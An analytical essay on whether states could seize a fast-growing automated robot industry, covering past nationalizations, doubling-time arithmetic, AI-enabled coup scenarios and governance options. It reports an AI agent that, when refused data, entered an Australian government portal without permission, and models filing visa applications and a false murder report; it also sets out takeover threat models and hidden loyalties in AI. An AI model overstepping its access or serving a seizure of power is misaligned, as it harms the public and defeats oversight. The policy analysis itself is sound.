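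Britain completed its takeover of the East India Company only after much of the Company's Bengal army mutinied in May 1857. The Crown took over on 1 November 1858, less than 18 months later. Most officials stayed in their posts, and the outgoing directors chose seven of the 15 members of the council that advised the new minister for India. But many of the Company's European troops protested that the state had transferred them without asking them or paying a new enlistment bounty, and about 10,000 took a discharge and went home. Shareholders kept receiving their dividend from Indian revenue, so compensating them cost the British Treasury nothing.

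The Company's army grew only about fourfold between the late 1770s and 1857. A self-replicating industry that doubled every year would grow that much in two years. Parliament could take its time because its own power was growing too, and because it could direct the Company's army long before owning it. But the Company conquered most of its territory under the Board of Control's supervision, often with the Board's approval.

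### What state ownership does to output

A state that takes over an industry also has to keep it growing. Oil has the longest record of nationalization, and the results range from collapse to steady growth. Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. The British technicians left, a British boycott kept buyers away, and output fell from 242 million barrels in 1950 to under 11 million in 1952. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, and the American companies kept helping to run it. Output rose from about 7.5 million barrels a day to about 10 million, partly because the Iranian revolution had cut Iran's supplies.

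Venezuela shows that losing staff can cut production even without a change of ownership, because the state already owned the oil company. Managers and engineers went on strike in December 2002 to force President Hugo Chávez out, and production dropped from about 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million. Chávez kept control and dismissed about 18,000 employees, including many of the most experienced. Most outside estimates suggest that production never fully recovered.

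Wolf and Pollitt (2008), in *Privatising National Oil Companies*, studied the opposite change by comparing 28 state oil companies before and after their first sale of shares to private investors. Over the seven years around the sale, output rose by 40%, capital spending rose by 47%, and employees per unit of output fell by 35%. The study has no control group, and governments choose which companies to sell and when. Many of the improvements also came before the sale, as managers prepared for it, so some may be due to the reforms that came with privatization rather than the sale itself.

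Comparisons between companies point the same way. Wolf's *Does Ownership Matter?* (2009) found that from 1987 to 2006, state oil companies extracted a smaller share of their reserves each year than private ones. But some governments hold oil back on purpose, to support the price or save it for later, so slower extraction doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. Timing also distorts before-and-after comparisons. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin's *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak, so output might have been disappointing afterwards under any owner.

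If nationalization simply reversed Wolf and Pollitt's result, output would be 29% lower. That is about half a doubling, so an industry that doubled every year would lose about six months. Capital spending rose only slightly more than output in their sample, so the study gives little reason to expect a state owner to reinvest a much smaller share of output. State oil companies are often overstaffed, but that would matter less in an industry where machines did the work. A ministry might still slow the industry by taking months to approve each new plant. Data from oil companies can't test this, because oil fields don't help build more oil fields the way robots could help build more robot plants.

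### Seizing an industry with almost no workers

The most consistent lesson from these cases is that people who know the plant have to keep running it. McAdoo kept the railwaymen and the British government kept the steelworkers, while Iran lost its technicians and Nexperia's headquarters lost its Chinese managers. These people could choose whom to work for, and pay or patriotism could sway them. In a self-replicating industry, most of that knowledge would be in AI systems that the owner had trained and that followed the owner's instructions. A government would have few employees to win over, but also few who could strike against it.

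Officials might be unable to run the plants even with a copy of the control software. A designer can build robots that accept only instructions carrying the owner's digital signature. The secret signing key might be in another country, or the owner might have split it among several people. Settings for furnaces and chip lines, maintenance histories and part designs might exist only in the AI systems' files.

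Owners and dealers have already used software to lock machines. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine – to find they've been remotely disabled* (Fylyppov and Lister, 2022) reports that in 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They shipped some of it as far as Chechnya, where it wouldn't start because the dealer had locked it remotely. One source in the article thought the thieves could still sell the machines for parts.

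Software locks can also be broken. When several Polish trains refused to start after repairs at an independent workshop, the workshop hired a hacker group called Dragon Sector. In a 2023 talk, *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains*, the hackers described how they found code that disabled trains after a stay at a competitor's workshop and got the trains running again. The manufacturer denied planting the code. Unlocking the trains took a few specialists months, but the trains' makers had not expected a government to attack the lock.

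Nexperia's case is more ambiguous. Losing its accounts seriously disrupted the Chinese unit for a few days, and about six months later it had a full replacement system. But the staff were still there to work around the problem, and SAP is a standard product. If the software had been operating the machines, production would have stopped until somebody replaced it.

No government has ever seized an industry run by AI systems, so whether they would cooperate with a new owner is conjecture. If the systems obey whoever holds the right credentials, a state that got the credentials would immediately have a complete workforce, and the takeover could be easier than any before it. If the owner has trained them to refuse everyone else, the state would have to retrain them or replace them with its own AI. Retraining requires the weights, and inspectors might miss a hidden loyalty. Replacement would work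 only if the state's AI could run unfamiliar plants. An owner might also order the machines to erase their software or wreck one another, which could leave a government less time to respond than it had with Jingye. Jingye could have ruined its furnaces by not buying coal, but that would have taken days, long enough for Parliament to meet.

The lesson about jurisdiction takes less guesswork because it depends on where the plants are rather than on who runs them. Suppose the imaginary firm Halden has $600 billion of automated plant in Ohio and $400 billion in England, and Washington seizes the Ohio plants. If the English plants can make everything they need, they keep doubling every year while American officials try to restart Ohio, and they overtake the Ohio plants after about seven months. If restarting took 11 months, as long as the Chinese half of Nexperia claims it needed to replace its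 wafers, the English plants would be worth about $755 billion by the end. If neither half could work without the other, both would stall, as Nexperia's nearly did, and the state would at least have stopped the growth.

Rescue was also easier because many outsiders know how to make steel and simple chips. A state's own engineers could probably run a robot industry's power stations and steelworks too, but they would struggle with its advanced chip plants and with robots that the AI had redesigned several times. A government might therefore take over most of the industry's capital and still be unable to make the industry replicate itself.

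Bank regulators have the most practiced routine for taking over a firm that runs on software. In March 2023 the American authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and reopened it under government control on Monday, offering its employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay. Regulators can move that fast because examiners have inspected a bank's records for years and know in advance what they will need. No government has such a routine for factories. A government could build one by requiring robot firms to deposit working copies of their control software and keys, then running one plant for a month without the owner's help. Firms that wanted to stay independent would have good reason to resist that test.

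## Would a government act in time?

Once a government decides to take over a plant, its people can be inside within a day. Reaching that decision can take far longer, because someone has to notice the industry, work out what it might become, persuade ministers and find a legal power to use. If no such power exists, the legislature has to create one. Let M be the number of months from noticing the industry to controlling it, and T the industry's doubling time in months. While the government gets ready, the industry grows by a factor of

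2^(M/T)

| Industry doubles every | Growth in 18 months | $1 trillion of plant becomes | Time for $1 trillion to reach $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8 times | $2.8 trillion | 28 months |
| 6 months | 8 times | $8 trillion | 14 months |
| 3 months | 64 times | $64 trillion | 7 months |
| 1 month | 260,000 times | $260,000 trillion | 10 weeks |

If the industry doubled every year, it would double one and a half times during an 18-month delay. It would still be worth only about 6% of the $50 trillion of fixed assets in the United States, and the government could seize it almost as easily as before. If it doubled every three months, it would double six times in the same period and end up with more factories and equipment than the rest of the country. If it doubled every month, it would have to reach 650 times the world's productive capital, which is impossible on Earth, so it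 would run out of land and energy before the officials were ready.

The last column assumes, as a guess, that a takeover becomes doubtful once the industry is worth a tenth of the country's fixed assets. Suppose the government could still take over an industry worth $25 trillion. It would then have 28 more months to act if the industry doubled every year, but only ten more weeks if it doubled every month.

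Officials would also have to guess whether growth will speed up. An industry that starts out doubling every year would grow 2.8 times in 18 months if its growth rate stayed constant. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, the industry would grow 3.6 times, so assuming constant growth would be a small error. If the growth rate doubles with every doubling of the stock, the industry would reach its physical limits in less than 18 months.

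All of this assumes that the state has no replicating industry of its own. Once it has one that grows as fast as the private industry, waiting no longer changes the ratio of their sizes. But if a rich state needs three years to catch up and 18 months to carry out a takeover, a takeover would protect it sooner.

### An owner who fights back

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a reason not to rely on a takeover. They argue that nobody today could secretly build a private army big enough to challenge a national one, because it would take many people a long time and the authorities would notice. AI might remove both obstacles, because AI systems could do years of weapons research in months and automated factories would have no workers to report what they were making.

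An executive with a near monopoly on advanced AI also wouldn't need an army in advance. They could build up ordinary industry and convert it to making weapons only "when challenged". In one illustrative scenario, a company automates its own AI research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and robots on a huge scale. When the government moves to split it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make weapons and seizes power. Until then the company had only grown, and the government had been concerned about competition rather than force.

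If the owner would never fight a takeover, waiting only makes it a bigger job. But if the owner would fight, a late attempt could be worse than none, because it would start the fight when the firm is strongest.

The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes the company has far better AI than the government. It also depends on how fast factories can switch to weapons. In the 1940s American manufacturers needed at least seven months from an order to the first unit. Robot factories might be much quicker, but an unprepared firm would struggle against a government that could put soldiers at its gates within a day. It would have far more time if the government sued to break it up, because the owner would know years before a court took anything away.

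A chief executive would also lack the authority over soldiers that coup leaders usually have. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. A minority can therefore succeed by convincing everyone else that it has already won. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution, which makes it hard for a company to look like the winner.

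Davidson also mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. He thinks powerful AI would weaken that check, since new rulers could replace people who refused to cooperate. A firm that ran on robots would already have replaced many of the workers who might refuse.

### Political obstacles

In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson expects the leading company to lobby fiercely, fight antitrust cases in court, and try to make the government overreliant on its services, all of which get easier as the company grows.

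Lobbyists would mainly argue that disrupting the company would badly damage the economy, and they would often be right. The Treasury would also have reason to hesitate, because the industry could bring in so much tax. An industry worth $5 trillion that doubled in a year would add $5 trillion of plant, and a 20% tax on that would raise $1 trillion, about a fifth of what the US government now collects.

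A product's popularity can be enough to stop a government from enforcing a law against it. The law requiring TikTok's sale set a deadline of January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the American business did not pass to a new joint venture until a year after the deadline.

Court cases are slower still. The Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of America's telephones, in November 1974, and the company split up in January 1984. The department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge's ruling on remedies in September 2025 did not break up the company. An industry that doubled every year would have grown about 550-fold during the first case and nearly 30-fold during the second. A judge can block a merger in weeks, but it would be unusual for one to stop a firm from building factories on its own land during a case.

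Relying on the firm's services also slows a government, because ministers would need replacements for whatever the firm supplied, including the robots in the state's own plants, before they could act.

Davidson also points out that the government would have "very strong national security reasons to intervene", since the company's industrial capacity could be turned into military power. This is the best reason to expect quick action, because intelligence and defence officials, who have faster tools than competition lawyers, would also be involved. But an official who worries most about a foreign rival might see the same factories as a source of weapons for his own country, and want them to grow.

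### What officials would see

A large robot industry would be very hard to hide. If its share of the country's electricity use matched its share of fixed assets, an industry worth $1 trillion would draw about 10 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's average demand. It would also need permits, trainloads of ore, and either grid connections or its own power stations, and satellites would photograph its new buildings.

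However, officials can see a building without knowing what it is for. Syria began building a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert around 2001. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by 2005, but they couldn't identify it until they received photographs of the inside in 2007. A robot industry could look like an ordinary investment boom, which governments usually welcome. Officials would most need to know how quickly the robots were making more robots, and the firm would know that long before anyone else did.

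A 2026 case in Australia shows how long a firm can take to pass on bad news. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was refused some data, so it got into an old government statistics portal without permission. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, but apparently no personal data. OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws, which staff reportedly checked once a day. Documents released in November show that someone read the email 36 hours later, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline).

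| Stage | Days | Growth if an industry doubled monthly | Growth if it doubled yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody at OpenAI had noticed | 54 | 3.4 times | 11% |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 30 | 2 times | 6% |
| The news moved up through the government | 9 | 23% | 2% |
| Total | 93 | 8.3 times | 19% |

The comparison with factories is loose. A firm would know from the start that it was building them, so the 54-day discovery stage would disappear, but the disclosure stage could be much longer. OpenAI took a month when it had only embarrassment to avoid, whereas a firm that needed time to grow would gain from every week of silence. Good contacts with a firm's leaders don't guarantee that they will mention a problem. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI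 safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that no Australian law required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion and that companies still decide for themselves whether to do so. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and in November accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. They include a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, reporting within a fixed time, and possibly a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. In September a minister hoped to introduce the bills before the end of the year, but Computertrends later reported that they would come in 2027. So even an angry government, dealing with a foreign company over an incident the company had already made public, needed more than half a year from the intrusion to get a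 bill before parliament.

OpenAI has become quicker, however. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had let it tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

### Washington's position

By December 2026 the American government had asked AI companies for a lot of information but made few binding rules. In June the president ordered a voluntary framework giving officials secure early access to the most advanced models, and a classified way to measure the models' hacking abilities (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves. The next day an official of the Federal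 Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named for the president's preferred term for AI. The FTC's chairman is also a member, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

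The force first told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. It called this a national security duty but didn't say how it would check compliance or what the penalty would be (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). The demand came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The company had also waited more than two months to tell the Philadelphia police that a murder report from one of its models was false, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*.

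The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is designing an early-warning system through which AI companies would report breaches, hacks and similar problems.

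Scott Kupor, another of its leaders, wants the government to verify companies' claims itself. He expects to enforce existing laws through the Justice Department, the FTC and the financial regulator. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* reports that legal experts doubt this will work, because lawmakers wrote the product-liability and anti-hacking laws without AI models in mind. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions.

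Officials have also begun to set deadlines under the accord. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Congress may press harder. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate the companies.

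These measures should help governments learn sooner about a misbehaving AI model, but they would do much less to reveal a robot industry. A firm whose machines did exactly what it told them while they doubled in number every few months would have no incident to report, and an auditor of model safety has no reason to count factories. The FTC could ask about industrial capacity, because it can order companies to report on their business even when it suspects no violation, but there is no public sign that its inquiry covers this.

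This administration also probably would not want to slow down a leading American firm. Clayton has rejected calls for a pause in AI development, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Kupor argues that slowing down at home would not stop rivals abroad (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). If a private robot industry were the country's best hope of staying ahead of China, the same reasoning would favour leaving it alone. However, an intelligence chief now leads AI policy, so a warning about a firm's military potential would reach someone in a position to act on it.

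### Shortening the delay

For officials, a firm's doubling time matters more than its size. Suppose one firm has $2 trillion of automated plant that doubles yearly and another has $100 billion that doubles monthly. The first would reach $5 trillion in 16 months and the second in less than six, so the smaller firm needs attention first.

Measuring a doubling time requires at least two counts of the same thing, such as working robots or machine tools, made a short time apart. An industry that doubled monthly could grow 4,096-fold between annual reports, or eightfold between quarterly ones.

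Some signs would show up before the totals became alarming:

- The firm makes many more robots but sells no more of them, because the extra ones go into its own plants.
- It applies for much more electricity than its sales can explain.
- It stops ordering an essential part that it always had to buy.
- It replaces the engineers and managers who could have told an inspector how the plants work.

The end of those orders is the most urgent sign, since an embargo would no longer stop the firm's growth.

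A reporting duty would help most if it had a deadline and a named official to receive the reports. If OpenAI had told Australia within 48 hours of finding the intrusion, and the news had reached the prime minister's office in a day, the government would have known about five weeks earlier. In five weeks, an industry that doubles every month would more than double, and one that doubles every year would grow by about 7%. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, and Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news item, says that the American force has urged agencies to do something similar. This could work for accidents, but a firm with a plan to outgrow the state would care little about a fine, so inspectors would have to check its reports against electricity bills, customs records and what they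 found in the plants.

Forethought's proposals address the point when a firm might convert its factories to weapons production. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want private companies to do no advanced AI-enabled weapons research without substantial government oversight, and they want armed forces to use AI from several independent suppliers. Neither rule would slow an ordinary robot factory. But if inspectors were already checking for weapons work, a firm would find it harder to prepare a conversion in secret, and it would need that preparation to complete the conversion before soldiers could stop it.

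Legislators could also decide in advance what would trigger a takeover. A firm could avoid a published trigger by staying just below it, splitting into several companies or building abroad. The trigger could also lead to a mistaken seizure, which would wreck a harmless business and put off investors. Officials can reduce the harm from mistakes by starting with inspections, which they could justify on much weaker evidence than a seizure.

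A government would have time to inspect, argue and legislate if the robot industry doubled yearly, but not if it doubled monthly. At monthly doubling, $1 trillion of plant becomes $5 trillion in ten weeks. If a new law took six weeks, as the TikTok law did in Congress, only four would remain for the inspections and the seizure, so the government would need to have the legal power before the alarm was raised.

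## If a state absorbs the industry, who controls it?

A successful takeover stops a private group from outgrowing the state, but it does not settle who inside the state would command the machines. In 1783, members of Parliament who opposed Fox's East India bill similarly feared the new commissioners more than they feared the Company. A robot industry would make the problem worse, because the people in charge would need few other people. A few officials who kept the signing keys from the rest of the government could command the whole robot workforce.

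### How rulers could come to need less consent

Governments depend on people who might refuse to cooperate. Binder argues that their need for taxpayers and soldiers has quietly kept them accountable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence as AI replaces them, adds the legal system to the list of things that depend on citizens. An industry that ran without workers could reduce that need in four steps:

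1. The machines start to pay for the government. Income and payroll taxes now supply about five-sixths of American federal revenue, so a government that ruined its workers would ruin itself. A 20% tax on the new plant of a $5 trillion industry that doubled every year would bring in as much as workers now pay within two to three years.
2. Strikes lose their force, because nobody can stop a power station or a railway by staying at home if machines run it.
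3. Robots replace soldiers. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, but a robot will refuse only if its makers trained it to.
4. AI systems replace officials, who can delay an order, leak it or resign over it. Governments also leave many legal powers unused for lack of staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use all of them, and could choose whose taxes to audit.

None of these steps is automatic. A state could own robot steelworks for decades and keep a human army and civil service.

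Courts and legislatures would feel the effects last, because they rely on other people to carry out their decisions. In 1952, Truman gave back the steel mills he had seized as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him. If he had refused, the managers running the mills would have had to choose between the president and the court, and he couldn't have counted on them to choose him. A president whose mills and guards took instructions only from him would not have to worry that they would side with the court.

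In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup, alongside AI executives and military officials. In one of their scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The head of state argues, plausibly, that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so nobody knows how the robots will respond to an illegal order until the head of state gives one.

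That gap would be hard to close. Today's military AI follows instructions, and a human operator is responsible for whether those instructions are legal. To resist a coup, robot soldiers would sometimes have to refuse orders that their commander insisted were lawful, and generals may not want machines that do this in a war.

Another of their scenarios does not require robots. A head of state moves all advanced AI development into one new agency, citing national security, and becomes the only person with unrestricted use of its best systems. The AI plans his election campaigns, selects opponents to take to court, and carries out a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. His advantage depends on having the only such AI, because opponents with equally good systems could see what he was doing and respond.

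Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions, but rarely in mature democracies. Davidson and his co-authors argue that automation could remove what protected those democracies, because robots need not share soldiers' loyalty to the constitution. They put no probability on these scenarios.

### What oil money did to governments

Binder compares automated states to countries whose rulers rely on oil revenue. Such rulers can ignore their people, and he thinks full automation could make every state a petrostate. Political scientists have studied this effect for decades as part of the "resource curse". The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and spend heavily on supporters, so people have less reason to demand a say in government and less to bargain with.

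The main challenge came from Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who objected that earlier studies compared different countries over short periods. Lasting features of a country, such as weak institutions, might therefore explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no systematic resource curse.

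*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data but let the effect of oil change around 1980. Like Haber and Menaldo, it found no strong evidence of a curse before then. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and five times as often as those producing at least $500.

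They attribute the change to governments taking over the oil. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, almost every oil-exporting developing country seized the companies' assets, and the money went to its rulers instead. These takeovers are the closest historical parallel to a state absorbing a robot industry, and they suggest that the curse came with state control. But oil prices also soared in 1973–74 and 1978–79, so rulers might have become much richer even without nationalization.

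Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the wider literature, including an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Ross points out that companies explore and drill less in badly governed countries, which would make oil look less harmful than it is. This counts against sceptics who suspect that the link arises because bad government leads countries to depend on oil. Scholars still disagree about the conditions under which oil does harm.

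Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms the rest. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, putting its petroleum income into a public fund. The oil record is therefore stronger evidence that a dictator who absorbed a robot industry would be hard to remove than that an elected government that did so would become a dictatorship.

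Robots might have a stronger effect than oil, because a ruler with oil wells still needs soldiers, police and clerks, and robots could do those jobs too. The sums could also be much larger. An industry that added $5 trillion of plant in a year would produce nearly $15,000 per American, far above the $500 threshold at which Andersen and Ross found the biggest gap.

People in a state like this need not be poor. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have given citizens public jobs, free health care and cheap fuel, but little power to choose who rules them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly includes both countries, along with Venezuela, among those where most citizens live in abject poverty. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI-driven growth could pay for better public services without higher tax rates. Even then, citizens would depend on the government's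 willingness to provide those services.

*Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI use per token, the small unit of text a model processes, and passing the law while governments still have a reason to care about citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would also give the government income that makes it less dependent on its citizens. To avoid this, the law would have to commit the money to citizens in a way that later governments would find hard to undo.

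### The case for state control

The fair comparison for state control is a private owner who already has most of the industry. Voters can't remove that owner, no legislature sets the owner's budget, and courts can do little to a firm that pays its taxes and breaks no law. An elected government faces all three checks. Anthropic could take a cabinet secretary to court for punishing its criticism, but no comparable procedure would stop a company's founder from dismissing his critics.

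Central control might reduce other dangers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their advanced AI development into one project. Western companies would then no longer neglect safety in a rush to beat one another. The project could also use the best government security, making the model weights harder to steal.

Both benefits, a slower race and better security, are less certain than they look. Regulation could slow the race between companies without merging them, and companies also compete to appear safer than their rivals. China might respond to a single project by speeding up. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

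The main drawback is that power becomes more concentrated. When a company and a government are separate, each can monitor the other and refuse its demands. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands over Claude, though it faced consequences. A state agency that built the same model would have had much less room to refuse its own government. The essay suggests that a single project could have checks and balances, and that many companies could sell access to its models. But a government could reverse these policies more easily than it could get rid of real rivals. The essay concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralizing is probably bad on balance.

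The case for centralizing is weaker still for a robot industry. The security argument is mostly about secrets that can be copied quickly, such as model weights. A government can guard those without owning the steelworks and power stations, which can't be stolen that way.

### Four ways to hold the industry

A government has options besides owning everything or leaving one owner alone. The table compares four arrangements for the United States. The third column lists who would have to agree before anyone could use the robots against the public, so a longer list is safer. The entries are rough judgements.

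| Arrangement | Speed of response | Who must agree to a misuse | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | Weeks at best to pass a law, then hours to give an order | Perhaps the president, an agency head and whoever holds the keys | High, because one chain of command has everything |
| State shareholding | Days to weeks if the owner consents | The owner, plus an official if the state has a veto | Medium, because the state profits from growth that it should be watching |
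| Compulsory licensing to rivals | Months or years for the order, then at least a year of building | At first the owner alone, later several firms | High at first, falling as the rivals grow |
| Several regulated private owners | Days if inspectors already have access, years if a firm needs breaking up | Most of the owners, or one that has outgrown the rest | Lowest while the owners are of similar size |

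Nationalization is the fastest way for a state to direct the industry and, for the same reason, the easiest to abuse. It also makes hidden loyalties in AI harder to find. Several developers of similar ability can test one another's AI, but if one developer is far ahead, only its own systems can check its AI properly, and those systems might have the same loyalties.

The American government has been moving towards owning shares in companies. In August 2025 it bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without getting a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Trump has since said that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic too. In November 2026 he said he had considered a stake in Nvidia, and Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that his treasury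 secretary objected that Nvidia didn't need government aid. Trump has ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies, according to Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*.

A stake like the US government's in Intel would do little to restrain a robot industry, because a 10% holder with no board seat can't stop the firm from building another factory. It might also protect the industry. If a $5 trillion industry doubled in a year, the government's 10% would gain $500 billion, giving the Treasury another reason not to interfere.

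Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two variations. Citizens could hold nonvoting shares, which would spread the money but not the control. The government could also hold a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions when public safety is at stake. The US government has held one in US Steel since Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, and can use it to block plant closures and moves of production abroad. A veto on new plants would be more useful against a robot industry. But US Steel's charter gives the veto to Trump by name while he is president, so a golden share can put a great deal of power in one person's hands.

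Compulsory licensing would create rivals instead of a new owner. In 1956 the American telephone company AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and his colleagues found that this increased invention, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. A robot firm that had to license its designs could also shut out competitors by keeping its control software or refusing to supply parts. Licensing can also be slow, as the AT&T case took seven years to settle. And if every licensee ran the original owner's AI, a hidden loyalty in that AI could affect them all.

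Several private owners would find it hardest to combine against the public, but this protection can weaken over time. Suppose five firms each own 20% of the industry. If four double in size every 12 months and the other doubles every ten, the faster firm will own half of the industry after ten years. If it doubles every six months, it will own half after two years. A regulator would have to compare growth rates and act early, by taxing the fastest firm more heavily or making it license whatever lets it grow faster. The owners might also collude, or pay lawmakers not to intervene. A private group that began alone would have no rivals, so the state would have to use one of the slower remedies to create some.

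### What Forethought recommends

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments not to put advanced AI development into one project unless they need to in order to reduce other risks. If governments do centralize, they should prefer partnerships with private companies to nationalization and let several organizations sell access to the results. The safeguards they suggest include:

- oversight by legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied governments
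- published rules that forbid using the AI for one person's or one party's political gain
- a division of authority that stops any single official from directing the project alone
- a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement

A state that had nationalized the only robot industry couldn't follow advice to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, because it would own the only supplier.

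Davidson and his co-authors also want oversight of any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons. That would include most of a self-replicating industry, even the parts a state already owned.

They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But they answer that some, such as the terms in a private supplier's contract, can't be changed without another party's consent, and that many leaders would seize power only if given an easy chance. The first point is weaker under nationalization, because the supplier no longer has a separate interest in refusing.

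Congress has the most bargaining power before the takeover, when a president who needs it to pass a law and provide trillions of dollars to compensate the owners has to accept its conditions. It could require that two or more bodies hold separate parts of the signing keys, and that the president's authority over the plants expire unless Congress renews it. Once the machines could fund and guard the government, a president would have much less reason to accept new conditions or keep to the old ones.
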